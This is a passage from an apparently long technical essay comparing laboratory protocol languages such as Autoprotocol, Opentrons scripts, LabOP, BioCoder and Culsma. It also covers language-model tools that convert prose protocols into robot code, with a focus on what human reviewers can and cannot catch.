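    small.transfer(5, solution, plate.wells()[3*i : 3*i + 3])
large.transfer(250, dye, plate.wells()[:48])
```

The loop runs 16 times and puts each solution into the next three wells. The last line adds the dye to all 48. This is far easier to understand than 312 lines of JSON, and the reader can see the rule for the triplicates directly instead of inferring it from a list of addresses.

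But the reviewer has to run the loop mentally to know where each solution goes. Python counts from zero, so the third solution has `i` equal to 2 and goes into wells 6, 7 and 8. In Opentrons' current interface, the numbers run down the columns, so these wells are G1, H1 and A2. In Autoprotocol, they run along the rows, so the same numbers refer to A7, A8 and A9. Someone who reviews both formats could easily approve the wrong layout.

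Volumes in Opentrons scripts have no units because the interface assumes microlitres. This convention goes back to the company's early robots. Opentrons' *API Reference* for the first model includes the command `aspirate(200, plate[0])`, and even the software's readable version omits the unit, giving "Aspirating 200 at" followed by the location. Omitting units is riskier for durations. If an author turned "incubate for 5" into `protocol.delay(5)`, the robot would wait five seconds, because the interface takes the first number as seconds. Autoprotocol would have rejected the 5 because it has no unit.

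By default, an Opentrons `transfer` command picks up one pipette tip and keeps it until the command is finished. In the loop, this means a fresh tip for each solution, which is reasonable. In the last line, it means one tip for all 48 wells. That tip delivers dye into a well that already contains protein, then returns to the dye and may carry some of the protein with it. Adding `new_tip="always"` would prevent this but use 48 tips. The corresponding function in Autoprotocol's library is also called `transfer`, but there the author has to ask for a single tip. A reviewer who has learned one library's default will misjudge scripts in the other, because the default isn't visible in the line itself.

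The script does have to specify the brand of plate, which a prose protocol can leave out. Bartley and colleagues note that a technician told to use a "96 well plate" will find a suitable one, but an Opentrons robot needs the brand because the dimensions differ between manufacturers. However, if a separate instrument reads the plate, the script might not include the wavelength, and the reviewer would need another document to find the most serious defect in the protocol.

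### Reading a program and checking a list

Suppose the author had typed `3*i + 2` instead of `3*i + 3`. Each solution would go into two wells, and 16 wells would contain only dye. The script would have one wrong character in a line that still looks sensible. A flat list would show 32 transfers instead of 48, with every third well missing. A person might overlook the gaps there too, but a program could easily count the transfers.

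Someone editing a flat list of transfers by hand can introduce a single wrong address, which is hard to spot among 48 transfers. A loop that treats every solution in the same way could not produce this error. Errors in a program tend to affect many wells in a pattern, so the results may look odd enough for somebody to investigate, whereas a single misplaced standard might just look like a bad replicate.

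For approval, the main advantage of a list is that it is fixed, apart from the vendor's defaults and the scheduling. A program can produce different steps when someone changes its inputs, so a reviewer who approved it last month has not necessarily approved today's run. Bartley and colleagues count the list's rigidity as a fault, because an Autoprotocol file can't take locations as inputs or work them out during the run. That does make a protocol harder to reuse, but it mostly helps a reviewer.

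Autoprotocol's lack of branches has a similar effect. It cannot express an instruction such as "measure again if the reading is out of range". Bartley and colleagues explain that such a protocol has to be split into several lists of instructions, and a person chooses the next list after seeing the result. This is slow, but it means someone looks at the data before the experiment continues. Repetition is more of a nuisance, because three identical washes become three copies of the same instructions and the reviewer has to check that the copies match.

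Software can check a list of instructions directly, by adding up volumes or looking for wells that are never filled, but it usually has to run or simulate a script first. OpenWetWare's *Year 3 BME Group Project 22-23*, a student comparison of robot languages, notes that the interface for the Opentrons OT-2 robot includes a simulator.

Reviewers can use both the script and the list of commands it generates. The JSON in Autoprotocol normally comes from a script, and users of Opentrons' first robot were instructed to generate the list of commands and review it before connecting to the machine. It would be sensible for the reviewer to read the script to understand what the author meant, and for software to check the list, since that is closer to what the robot will do. The reviewer could then look at a summary of the list, such as a map of the plate, instead of reading all of it. This judgement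 is based on how the formats work, not on a trial with reviewers.

### Where Autoprotocol stands now

Autoprotocol developed alongside Transcriptic, a cloud-laboratory company, and its documentation still directs users to Transcriptic's website for the container inventory. Transcriptic later merged with 3Scan to form Strateos. The Python package lists "The Autoprotocol Development Team" as its maintainer, and its latest version is 10.3.0, from 2023.

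In April 2023, Strateos announced that it would reorganise around building automated laboratories at its customers' sites, using its LodeStar software. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Strateos shifts strategy to on-site cloud labs* (2023) reported that the company attributed the change to customer demand. The library's releases ended the same year, which suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. Strateos had also run a robotic laboratory in San Diego for the drug company Eli Lilly. According to Fierce Biotech, Lilly has since sold most of it to Arctoris, a contract research company, which moved the equipment to Oxford.

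It is unclear whether any laboratory still accepts Autoprotocol files from outside customers. Private installations built by Strateos may use the format internally. LabOP could still export to Autoprotocol in 2023 and took many of its definitions of laboratory operations from Autoprotocol, so parts of it may stay in use even if the format is abandoned.

Cloud laboratories now seem to emphasise their own websites and software over a shared file format. At Emerald Cloud Lab, researchers design and control experiments through a digital interface, according to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*. Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, also sells experiments through a cloud service, and Hoodline (2026) quotes its chief executive as saying that scientists can order one for as little as $39. Such trade and local news coverage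 gives little detail about what the customer submits. A reviewer can usefully ask such a laboratory whether it will provide the full list of steps, with the laboratory's defaults filled in, before the run starts.

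## LabOP and other languages written for both people and machines

Autoprotocol gives a machine the detail it needs, but a person has to read hundreds of lines to follow a simple assay. Several groups have tried to create a language that suits both. BioCoder (2010) and LabOP (2023) store a protocol as code or data, from which software writes an English version. Culsma (2026) instead uses a single text meant for scientists to read and machines to run. Reviewers who rely on the generated English have to trust the software that wrote it, and they need to understand code to review a protocol in Culsma.

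### Why LabOP was designed

LabOP, the Laboratory Open Protocol language, began as PAML, the Protocol Activity Modeling Language. Its developers had taken part in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that involved more than 100 researchers at more than 20 organisations, several of which ran automated laboratories with different equipment. According to Bartley and colleagues, the participants struggled to share protocols and reproduce experiments, and biologists and automation specialists had trouble communicating with each other.

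LabOP's developers decided that a common language should translate into ordinary English, run on different makes of equipment and describe any kind of workflow. They thought no existing language did all three. Prose was too vague for a machine, and languages such as Autoprotocol were too closely tied to one laboratory. They built LabOP mostly by combining existing standards and claim little novelty for the individual parts.

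### Three layers

LabOP has three layers:

- **Operation libraries** define the actions a laboratory can perform. The first four libraries come largely from Autoprotocol. Where Autoprotocol describes mixing with a pipette as a series of small liquid movements, LabOP has a more general action that a person would recognise.
- **Protocols** arrange those actions into a workflow.
- **Execution records** describe what happened in a particular run, including the time of each step and the data it produced.

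The middle layer is based on UML, a standard way of drawing software and business processes. A protocol is a graph of actions joined by links, and tokens travel along the links. An action starts when a token has arrived on every incoming link. It uses up those tokens and sends new ones along its outgoing links. Some tokens only control the order of actions, while others carry data, such as a set of wells or a wavelength.

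Bartley and colleagues illustrate this with a method that hundreds of laboratories have used to calibrate plate readers. The experimenter puts water in four wells of a 96-well plate and LUDOX, a suspension of silica particles, in four more, then measures the absorbance of all eight at 600 nm. In LabOP, this happens as follows:

1. A start token triggers the action that obtains an empty plate, which produces a token carrying the plate's wells.
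2. A "fork" copies that token for the actions that select wells for water, for LUDOX and for measurement.
3. The water and the LUDOX go in, in either order or at the same time.
4. The plate reader measures the eight wells.

The three-step method becomes a graph of 11 nodes. The measurement needs only wells and a wavelength as data, and both exist before anyone has added liquid, so the correct order depends on the control links. If one of these links were missing, the graph would allow reading an empty well, and a reviewer might not notice the missing line in a diagram.

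Unlike Autoprotocol, LabOP can include decisions, such as whether to repeat a reading. Software or a person can make the decision, so an author can build a human check into the protocol.

LabOP uses sample arrays, an idea from an earlier laboratory system, Aquarium, to avoid naming every well separately. The 48 wells of the Bradford assay, which took 48 lines in the Autoprotocol reading step, are written as `A1:H6`. This is much easier to read, but the reviewer has to know the convention. "Wells A1 to D2" means eight wells if it describes a rectangle, 12 if someone counts down the columns and 38 if they count along the rows. LabOP uses the rectangle, but someone reading a printed English version might not know that.

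LabOP also gives materials standard identifiers. The calibration example links water and LUDOX to their entries in PubChem, a public database of chemicals, where a reader can find their purity and supplier. These links would settle many questions about which reagent the author meant, but they might not reveal the detergent in the Bradford example's lysis buffer, because a buffer mixed in the laboratory may have no entry.

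### From source code to a paper protocol

The measuring step looks roughly like this in LabOP's Python library:

```python
wells = protocol.primitive_step("PlateCoordinates",
    source=plate.output_pin("samples"), coordinates="A1:D2")
reading = protocol.primitive_step("MeasureAbsorbance",
    samples=wells.output_pin("samples"), wavelength=wavelength)
```

The first command selects eight wells, and the second passes them to the measuring action. The wavelength has no value here because it is an input to the whole protocol. In the example in *LabOP*, Bioprotocols' documentation for the software, the user supplies 600 nanometres when asking for the English version.

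To produce that version, LabOP simulates a run of the protocol. It moves tokens through the graph, and each time an action starts, a converter describes the action in the chosen format. The result is a transcript of the simulated run. Bartley and colleagues built converters for three formats:

- For a person, the measuring step becomes an English instruction in Markdown, a simple text format that converts easily to a web page or PDF. They call the result a "paper protocol".
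- For Autoprotocol, it becomes a JSON instruction to measure a named group of wells.
- For an Opentrons robot, the converter writes a script and chooses the specific plate that the robot needs.

The outputs can differ in how the plate is chosen. The source specifies only a "96 well plate", so a technician following the paper protocol chooses one. The Autoprotocol converter searches Strateos's inventory for one. The Opentrons converter lists the laboratory's plates that meet the description and picks one arbitrarily, although a laboratory can substitute its own rule. An opaque 96-well plate would meet this description but ruin an absorbance reading, so the source would have to specify a clear one.

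The printed example has no decisions in it, so it doesn't show what a technician would see if the protocol could continue in two ways and the simulation had followed only one.

### What LabOP's validation checks

One of LabOP's design requirements is "verification and validation of protocol completeness and coherence". Bartley and colleagues implemented this as a check of the data structure. They wrote rules for how the parts of a protocol must fit together, and a validator lists any violations. Their example is a protocol whose start, end and parameters are not connected to one another. The validator does not look for missing controls, although a reviewer could easily read the requirement that way.

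| Function | Status in the 2023 paper |
|---|---|
| Check that the parts of a protocol are properly connected | Implemented |
| Write English, Autoprotocol and Opentrons versions | Implemented |
| Choose a plate from the laboratory's stock | Implemented, but the choice is arbitrary |
| Build a timetable from time limits on the steps | Demonstrated on the calibration method |
| Check whether a container would overflow | "Can be implemented" using the simulation |
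| Reason about what a sample contains | Future goal |

BioCoder already had a check for overfilled containers in 2010. Bartley and colleagues clearly understood why such checks matter, since they warn that an automated system can't be relied on to repair a faulty protocol, which could damage equipment or endanger staff.

LabOP would probably expose the missing unit in the flawed Bradford protocol, because its documented way of entering a quantity takes a number and a unit together. The "diluted lysate" would stand out if the author tried to link it to the step that made it, but the author could instead declare it as a starting material, and the graph would then be properly connected. The structural check would not catch the wrong wavelength, the shortage of dye or the missing zero standard.

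### When the approved text and the robot's file differ

A reviewer may approve a printed English protocol before a robot runs the Opentrons script generated from the same source. Mistakes by the protocol's author should appear in both. If the source wrongly gives a wavelength of 450 nm, the English will too, and a biologist is much more likely to notice the error there than in JSON. Generated English is therefore a reasonable place to look for scientific errors.

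The English version is much less useful for finding errors made by the converters. Each converter is a separate program, so the one that writes the robot's script could mishandle a range of wells while the English remains correct. The reviewer would then approve a different experiment from the one the robot performs.

The two outputs can also differ when both converters work as intended. The user supplies inputs such as the wavelength for each simulated run, so someone could print the protocol with one value and later generate the robot's script with another. Where a protocol allows two steps in either order, LabOP picks an order at random, so the printed order may differ from the robot's. This does no harm in the calibration method, but it would if the order mattered and the author had forgotten to specify it.

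The robot's file generally cannot be converted back to LabOP, because the other formats hold less information than LabOP. For example, Autoprotocol's flat list does not show that repeated steps came from a loop.

The five students' project on OpenWetWare provides some independent evidence of how well the conversion works. In 2023, they wrote two common methods for joining pieces of DNA, Gibson and Golden Gate assembly, in both LabOP and Opentrons' own interface. They ran both versions on an Opentrons robot and compared the logs. The Gibson logs matched, and the Golden Gate logs differed only in two extra calibration steps. However, the students had to modify LabOP's conversion files to get these results, with advice from one of LabOP's developers. A laboratory without that help might have had a less accurate conversion.

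The students' comparison of simulated and actual runs was less reassuring. For the LabOP versions, the two logs differed by 27 steps for Golden Gate and 29 for Gibson, mostly because the robot drew up and dispensed liquid at a different speed from the simulation. They also tested the methods with coloured water and found that some liquid stayed in the pipette tips. The final volumes in the Gibson reactions were off by an average of 26%. Checking that the English, the script and the log agreed would not have revealed this, so a physical rehearsal is still worthwhile.

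Some newer tools separate the two outputs even further. PUDU's *End-to-end workflow* describes DNA assembly software in which one program writes Opentrons scripts and another writes Markdown guides. The guides are intended for laboratories without the robot, and using them to approve a robot's script would be risky. For plating bacteria, PUDU also produces a coloured grid that shows the sample and dilution for each well. A reviewer would probably learn more from the grid than from a long list of transfers, as long as the grid comes from the same run as the script.

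With LabOP, it would be safest to generate both versions from one simulated run with the same inputs. This may already be possible, because LabOP's command for running a protocol accepts a list of converters. LabOP also prints a version tag on each paper protocol, so the reviewer can check that the paper copy matches the current source. When somebody revises a protocol, ordinary software can show the changes between the old and new English versions, and the reviewer can concentrate on those.

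### BioCoder's early tests of generated English

Ananthanarayanan and Thies had dealt with many of these problems in 2010. In BioCoder, each laboratory instruction in the C++ program prints an English step as the program runs. Loops and conditions don't appear in the text, so an instruction in a loop that repeats ten times appears as ten steps. If the program has a setting for the type of bacteria, it prints a protocol for the type the author selected.

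The developers put much of their work into making the English sound natural. If two consecutive steps add liquid to the same tube, the second doesn't repeat the tube's name. They also added high-level instructions, such as one for a table of mixtures, because software could not easily turn a long series of small mixing commands back into a table. LabOP's designers similarly replaced Autoprotocol's small pipetting movements with a general mixing action.

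BioCoder also assigns definite meanings to vague words. It has a four-point scale of mixing intensity: tapping, stirring, inverting and vortexing. "Resuspend" and "dissolve" count as the same intensity as "vortex", so a reader may see three different words for what would be the same action on a machine. If an author leaves a volume undefined, the English text shows a symbol in its place, and calculations based on it appear as formulas. A reviewer can therefore see that the volume is missing, which a default value would have hidden.

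The most serious mismatch between the English and machine versions comes from comments. Protocols contain warnings for people, such as "do not vortex!", that a machine can ignore. BioCoder prints these comments in the English version and leaves them out of the machine's instructions. One of the student testers wrote a centrifugation step as a comment. The English version would still have included the step, but the machine's instructions would have omitted it, and a reviewer reading the English would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

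For the main laboratory test, Ananthanarayanan and Thies took a plant-DNA protocol that one laboratory had used for years and rewrote it in BioCoder. The BioCoder version had 225 instructions and took about a week at the bench. An undergraduate who had never worked with plant DNA followed only the English text generated from it. She was the same student who had misunderstood the instruction to wash with ethanol in another protocol. Her supervising professor judged her results comparable to those of earlier interns, who had used the original. She could ask a mentor for help. According to the mentor, she asked about equipment, why certain reagents were added and what results to expect, but the protocol itself did not confuse her.

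This is good evidence that the English contained enough detail for that experiment, but it is only one run by one student. Because the source protocol already worked, the test could not show whether someone reading the English would notice a bad protocol.

The coding study also incidentally tested whether the English preserved the program's meaning. The first protocol the two students coded was BioCoder output, so they were turning the English back into code. Both recovered the original instructions, apart from two mistyped numbers, some small differences in parameters, and one student's use of "vortex" for "resuspend". This suggests that the translation lost little, at least for a fairly short and familiar method. However, their code also had the original's empty-tube error, which nobody noticed until the volume check.

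No machine ran any of these protocols. Ananthanarayanan and Thies said that automation with BioCoder had "yet to be demonstrated", so they tested the English only against the source, not against a robot's actions.

### Culsma and the single text

Chen, Sun and colleagues argue in *Culsma* (2026), a preprint, that AI systems which plan experiments and run them automatically need protocols that are both readable and executable. They claim that a bench scientist can read and verify a Culsma protocol and that an automated pipeline can run the same text without translating it again. Culsma uses no generated English, so if they are right, the reviewer would approve the actual instructions. The abstract offers a working implementation as evidence, but neither it nor the software's documentation mentions a test with readers.

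An example from Culsma's *Protocols and Bindings*, part of that documentation, gives some idea of what the reader would face:

```text
let target = tube(label = "Target", capacity = 100uL);
target << [source:5uL];
```

The first line declares a tube that holds 100 µL. The second moves 5 µL into it from `source`, a tube declared earlier. A biologist could probably learn this in a few minutes, and the units are easy to see. The `<<` symbol always means that material moves, while `=` can change a value but never a container's contents, so a reader can find every transfer by searching for `<<`.

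Longer Culsma protocols may be harder to follow because one protocol can call another, which may be in a different file. In one documented example, a preparation protocol has a default volume of 10 µL. If the main protocol calls it without stating a volume, the reviewer sees no number on that line and has to look up the default elsewhere. The software reports missing or unknown inputs and protocols that call each other in a circle, but there is no reason for it to report a default, which is a legitimate value.

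Using a single text also doesn't eliminate every translation step. Before a run, Culsma expands the calls into a plan, and a driver then connects the plan to a device. The reviewer reads the text the pipeline starts from, which is closer to the experiment than a separate English summary, but an error in the driver could still change what happens.

Culsma may help reviewers more through its summary of materials. According to the software package's page, each run prints the amount of every material used, and for stock reagents, this is the amount withdrawn. In the Bradford assay, the summary should therefore show 12 mL of dye. A reviewer could compare that with the 10 mL in the original without adding up 48 wells.

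Culsma's developers report that version 1.0.9 of the package covers all 173 source steps in their benchmark. This is encouraging evidence of the range of protocols the language can describe, but they chose the benchmark themselves, and covering a step doesn't show whether a biologist would understand the result or notice a mistake in it. They offer the software as is and will consider only narrow, reproducible faults, so a laboratory that depends on Culsma should expect to support it itself.

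### XDL and chemistry

XDL, the Chemical Description Language, is a similar language for chemistry. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes protocols made of commands such as Add, Stir and Filter, which act on named reagents and vessels. A program called the Chempiler converts them into instructions for the equipment in a particular laboratory. King notes that researchers have used XDL to turn procedures from the chemical literature into protocols that machines can run.

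A chemist could reasonably review an XDL protocol, since its commands resemble ordinary synthesis steps. But the equipment runs the Chempiler's output, which also depends on a description of how the vessels and pumps are connected. If that description is wrong, a correct XDL protocol could send liquid to the wrong place, so the reviewer needs some assurance about the equipment as well as the chemistry.

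### How widely these languages are used

LabOP has had little visible use. In 2023, Bartley and colleagues still listed its use in collaborations between laboratories as a goal, and the OpenWetWare students found few real projects that used it. King mentions LabOP in his 2026 review as an example of what such a language can do, but this is not evidence that laboratories have adopted it.

LabOP also shows few signs of active maintenance. Bioprotocols' *Releases* lists only two releases, one called "Release for final delivery". Bartley and colleagues had support from US defence contracts, so the name may mark the end of funded work. The working group's page, *Bioprotocols*, dates the last major workshops to October 2022, though a biology student proposed a converter for Hamilton robots in 2023 (Luiza, 2023, *Advancing Reproducible Science through Open Source Laboratory Protocols as Software*).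 The group's funding page shows five contributors and offers membership of the steering committee for $25,000 a year. The code remains public, but laboratories adopting it today should probably plan to maintain it themselves.

These protocols have spread slowly, most obviously because they are hard to write. To use LabOP, the students needed some knowledge of three other standards as well as Python, and they found the documentation thin. Bartley and colleagues accept that many experimentalists can't program with the library directly, so they introduced LabOPed, a visual editor in which users assemble protocols from blocks. pythonLab, another language for laboratory processes, reduces the burden by using ordinary Python syntax. Its software converts the code into a graph instead of executing it.

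Language models may now do much of the writing, which weakens this objection. But someone still has to check the result, and a reviewer who couldn't have written the code may struggle to do that.

A laboratory with one kind of robot also gains little from a general language. The students obtained nearly the same actions from LabOP and from Opentrons' own interface, but LabOP took more work. They still thought that portable languages would be more useful in the long term, because a script written for Opentrons can't run on another company's robot. That benefit depends on other laboratories using the same language and on somebody writing a good converter for each machine, so the first laboratories to adopt it put in most of the effort before there is anyone to exchange protocols with. New languages also keep appearing, including Culsma and BPL in 2026, which makes it harder for any one to become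 the standard.

*PRISM* criticizes protocol languages more broadly, as static, tied to particular equipment and weak at checking whether an experiment is physically possible. The first two complaints apply better to Autoprotocol than to LabOP, which allows decisions within a protocol and can choose equipment when the protocol runs. The third is fair, since LabOP's developers left the overflow check for later. It also matters most to reviewers, who would have more reason to ask for LabOP protocols if the software could do some of that checking for them.

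## Converting prose protocols into structured ones

Software can check very little until a protocol is in a structured form, but most scientists still write prose. Somebody has to convert it, and language models increasingly do this work. The difficulty for a reviewer is that a conversion can change the experiment without leaving any sign. Suppose a structured protocol contains the line "incubate for 5 minutes". Several things might have happened:

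- The author wrote "5 minutes", and the conversion is correct.
- The author wrote "5", and the software guessed the unit.
- The author wrote "5 minutes, and read the plate within an hour", and the software dropped the time limit.
- The author wrote "5 minutes" by mistake for a reaction that needs 50, and the software turned the mistake into a perfectly valid instruction.

The line is the same in every case, so a reviewer who sees only the structured version can't tell which of these happened. The edits to BioPlanner's files suggest that bad conversions are common enough to worry about.

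### Repairing the prose first

Li and colleagues designed LabCompiler to catch errors before they reach the structured version. It works in four stages:

1. A language model looks for defects in the prose and repairs them.
2. The model turns the repaired text into a graph of operations, which records the materials each operation uses and the earlier operations it depends on.
3. Fixed rules translate this "semantic" graph into a "canonical" one made up of 26 standard actions, such as `liquid_transfer`, `incubation` and `plate_reading`.
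4. The software groups related actions, assigns each group to a device or a person, and writes code for the devices.

In the first stage, the model tries to fix each defect with the smallest possible change. LabCompiler then compares the new version with the original to check that the defect is gone and the rest of the protocol is intact. If the new version fails, the model tries again, up to 12 times. A protocol that still fails does not move on to the next stage.

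The model may supply missing information only if the available evidence or a justified inference supports it. Otherwise, it must leave the ambiguity for a person to resolve. An ambiguity that makes the steps impossible to work out stops the process, but a less serious one stays in the files as an open question while the later stages continue. A reviewer should therefore look for open questions even when the device code is ready.

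LabCompiler labels a protocol "verified" once it passes this stage. Li and colleagues explain that the label does not prove that the protocol is scientifically correct, but a reviewer who saw it on a file could easily think it does.

### A record of each repair

LabCompiler records the problem, the supporting evidence and the correction for each repair it accepts. The invented entries below show what these records might look like for four of the defects in the Bradford protocol. LabCompiler might not find all four defects.

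| Original text | Correction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Prepare 10 mL" of dye reagent | 12 mL | 48 wells at 250 µL each |
| "Read the absorbance at 450 nm" | 595 nm | The dye supplier's manual |
| "Incubate for 5" | 5 minutes | The manual's range of 5 minutes to an hour |
| "Lysis buffer" | None; a question for the scientist | The protocol does not list the buffer's contents |

The evidence matters as much as the correction. A reviewer can confirm the volume of dye in a few seconds and look up the wavelength in the manual. If the only evidence were that 595 nm is "standard for this assay", the reviewer would have to trust the model or find the manual themselves. The question about the buffer may be the most useful entry, because the reviewer can pass it to the person who made the buffer.

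The record omits any defect that the model missed, such as the absence of a zero-protein standard. It might also omit accidental changes the model made while rewriting a sentence. LabCompiler's comparison with the original should catch those, but an ordinary program that highlights differences between two texts would be an easy second check. Li and colleagues did not test whether the repair records were accurate or helped anyone review a protocol.

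### Linking each step to its sentence

Every operation in LabCompiler's semantic graph has a field for the text it came from. If the model had overlooked the wrong wavelength in the Bradford protocol, the reading step would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "operation_id": "op-07",
  "operation_type": "measure_absorbance",
  "source_text": "Read the absorbance at 450 nm.",
  "objects": [{"name": "assay plate", "role": "measurement target"}],
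  "parameters": {"wavelength": "450 nm"},
  "dependencies": ["op-06"],
  "operation_details": {}
}
```

The reviewer can see that the 450 nm was already in the text. They can also compare the sentence with the fields below it and notice if the software has dropped a condition. With a BioPlanner conversion, they would first have to find the matching sentence in the original.

LabCompiler's rules may split one operation into several standard actions or merge several operations into one, but each action keeps its source text and a note of how the rules derived it. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an instruction to add dye to every occupied well becomes 17 separate transfers, each linked to the same operation. A reviewer could read the instruction once and let software confirm that the 17 transfers match it. Quantities also keep their original wording, such as "200 uL", beside the standardised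 number and unit.

The source text comes from the repaired protocol. If LabCompiler had changed 450 nm to 595 nm, the sentence in this field would also contain 595 nm, and the reviewer might assume the author wrote it. Only the repair record or the original document would show otherwise.

The links also run from steps to sentences, so a sentence that the model skipped doesn't appear in the graph. Software could easily list the sentences with no step attached. Some would be harmless background, but the list would be short and would show a reviewer where to look for lost instructions.

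### Values that the prose leaves out

LabCompiler does not invent numbers to fill fields. If the protocol gives no duration for an incubation and the repair stage has no basis for adding one, the graph has no duration field for that step. A missing field is easy to overlook, however, and an empty field labelled "duration" would be more noticeable.

Earlier work aimed to fill such gaps automatically. In 2024, Shi, Meng and colleagues, in *Expert-level protocol translation for self-driving labs*, set out to convert protocols for robots without human help. Converters such as the one for XDL, the chemistry language, relied on rules that specialists had written by hand, and someone would have had to repeat that work for every other science. Shi and colleagues generated the language and its rules automatically from existing protocols. They divided the conversion into three levels:

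- **Syntax:** separating each operation from its conditions, and recognising loops such as "repeat the titration until the endpoint is reached".
- **Semantics:** supplying values that the text leaves out.
- **Execution:** following the steps in order to see whether they can work. A flask that receives 35 mL of water and then another 25 mL has to hold at least 60 mL.

They reported that the system performed about as well as human experts at translating protocols.

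At the semantic level, Shi and colleagues distinguish between values that authors omit because every expert knows them and values that may be missing without anyone having noticed. "Room temperature" belongs to the first group, and they take it to mean 20 to 25 °C. An instruction to centrifuge a sample without a speed or a duration belongs to the second. A robot needs both kinds of value, but a reviewer should treat them differently. Filling in room temperature is usually safe, but choosing a centrifuge speed is a decision about the experiment, and the reviewer needs to know if software made it.

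Fixed rules can add values to a protocol, as language models can. In *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model structures the protocol and fixed rules turn the structured steps into robot commands. In the paper's printed example, the rules turn "room temperature" into 20 °C and "remove previous solution" into a command to remove 100 µL. Both values are reasonable, but neither appears in the step that the rules started from.

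ProtoPilot also has stored routines that turn vague instructions into values a robot can use. According to *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*, it can pause at important points to ask the user whether the materials are available, whether the instruments can do the work and whether anything needs adjusting. The user can then correct an assumption, but only if they can see which values the software added.

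### How much survives the conversion

Li and colleagues tested LabCompiler's conversion on 50 protocols. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each canonical graph with its source and scored it out of 5, and the researchers rescaled the scores to be out of 100. They also tested a version that skipped the semantic graph and converted the text directly into the 26 standard actions.

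| What the judges scored | With the semantic graph | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 96.4 | 88.6 |
| Details, such as amounts and conditions | 96.2 | 87.6 |
| Relations between operations | 94.6 | 85.4 |

The semantic graph helps, and it also makes the result depend less on how a protocol is worded. When the researchers reworded the protocols without changing their meaning, the new graphs scored between 95.8 and 98.2 for agreement with the old ones, compared with 83.2 to 89.7 without the semantic graph.

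Scores in the mid-90s can still leave room for a fair number of errors. The 96.2 for details is an average of 4.81 out of 5. If every imperfect graph scored 4, which the judges gave for minor problems, about one protocol in five had a detail wrong. If every imperfect graph scored 3, the highest mark allowed after a critical error, about one in ten did. The published averages fit either case, and the second would be much worse for a reviewer who had stopped reading the originals.

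Biologists also reviewed all 50 graphs. Separately, to check the language models' scoring across the study, pairs of experts rescored 30% of the outputs without knowing the models' scores. For each task, the experts' average was within two points of the models' average. This supports the overall scores, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and Li and colleagues do not report how often the experts and models agreed on individual protocols. Experts can also disagree considerably with each other. When three scientists blindly ranked protocols from ProtoPilot and six other systems, one put ProtoPilot first for 38% of the tasks, and the other two did so for 82% and 91%.

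LabCompiler loses much more when it writes device code. In a test on 100 protocols, experts marked 376 groups of actions as suitable for automation. On average, LabCompiler's code passed the checks for the chosen device in 63.3% of these groups, a measure called device executability. The two language models again scored the code's fidelity, giving it an average of 53.8 out of 100. Both results were far better than those of the underlying model alone (29.4% and 25.5), but the code still leaves a lot for people to correct.

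The fidelity score counts missing or unusable code as zero. The code that passed therefore averaged roughly 85 (53.8 divided by 0.633), so some of it would have run without doing quite what the protocol required. That is more dangerous than code that fails to run, because it produces no error message. The tests included no laboratory experiments, so they can't show how many of these differences would have affected a result.

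ProtoPilot's results show even more clearly that passing a device's checks and following the protocol are different achievements. ProtoPilot converts a scientific aim into a protocol, then into a detailed procedure for a person, a procedure for the device and finally code, with checks between the stages. Its developers compared it with 12 other systems on 294 tasks. These are the results for four of the 13:

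| System | Code that passed the checks | Fidelity to the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPilot | 96.6% | 94.1 |
| LabScript-AI | 64.6% | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.7% | 98.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.5% | 97.9 |

ProtoPilot passed the device checks far more often than any of the 12 other systems, but seven of them had higher fidelity. The general-purpose models may have copied the procedure carefully but made mistakes in the robot's commands, while ProtoPilot changed more of the procedure to make it run. The published scores are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right. Either way, a reviewer should not treat a successful device check as evidence that the code matches the protocol.

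The check on ProtoPilot's code compares the code's parameters with the device procedure, which software has already rewritten several times. If an earlier stage changed a volume and that stage's check missed it, the code could match the device procedure and still be wrong. It would therefore be sensible for at least one check, by a person or by software, to compare the final steps directly with the original text.

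### Using a second model to check the first

Choi and colleagues' system directly compares the structured protocol with the original. One language model, the parser, divides a protocol into tasks for a person and tasks for the robot. Fixed rules expand the robot's tasks into commands, so an instruction to wash a plate four times becomes 34 commands. A second model, the validator, then checks the original, the structured version and the commands against each other for missing steps, wrong values and steps in the wrong order. It returns any errors to the parser, which has three attempts in all.

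The researchers tested seven parsers and three validators on 30 commercial protocols for ELISA, a plate assay that uses antibodies to detect a substance. They scored the results against reference versions agreed by experts, where 1 is perfect. Two of the validators, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, approved conversions too readily and made almost no difference to accuracy. Feedback from the third, Claude Sonnet 4.6, helped much more, raising the scores of two middling parsers from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8.

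Yet even Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved some very poor work. The weakest parser, GPT-4.1-nano, had an accuracy of only about 0.13 after corrections, but Sonnet approved about 40% of its protocols. Even if the rejected protocols had all scored zero, the approved ones would have averaged only about 0.33 (0.13 divided by 0.4). Newer models may be stricter, but a reviewer has little reason to rely on a second model's approval unless somebody has measured how often it approves bad conversions.

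Choi and colleagues' illustration of the parser appears to be missing a step. The person's tasks include filling reservoir 3 with an enzyme reagent, but the robot's tasks go from reservoir 2 to reservoir 4 and never use it. An ELISA of this type produces no colour without the enzyme. The researchers may have shortened the list to fit the figure. Still, a prepared reagent that goes unused is a good clue for a reviewer, and software could find it without knowing anything about the assay.

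The researchers also ran a real Bradford assay on five samples of fetal bovine serum. GPT-5 converted the protocol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved it at the first attempt, and the robot read the plate at the correct 595 nm. The samples' absorbances lie between those of the standards at 10 and 15 µg/mL, but the published concentrations are only 2.2 to 4.5 µg/mL. A straight line through the published standards gives about 13 to 16 µg/mL. The researchers may have corrected the samples and standards for background in different ways. The cause probably lies in the calculation, which the validator's tests of steps, values and order were not designed to check.

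### Where LabCompiler finds the errors

LabCompiler is better than its underlying language model at recognising errors, but the experiment doesn't show that its structured format makes errors easier to find, because LabCompiler checks the prose for errors before the graph exists.

Li and colleagues tested error detection on 2,000 protocols, each with one planted error from one of their four error families. A system had to identify the error's family and repair the protocol. The table gives averages over the four families.

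| System | Named the right type of error | Repair score out of 100 |
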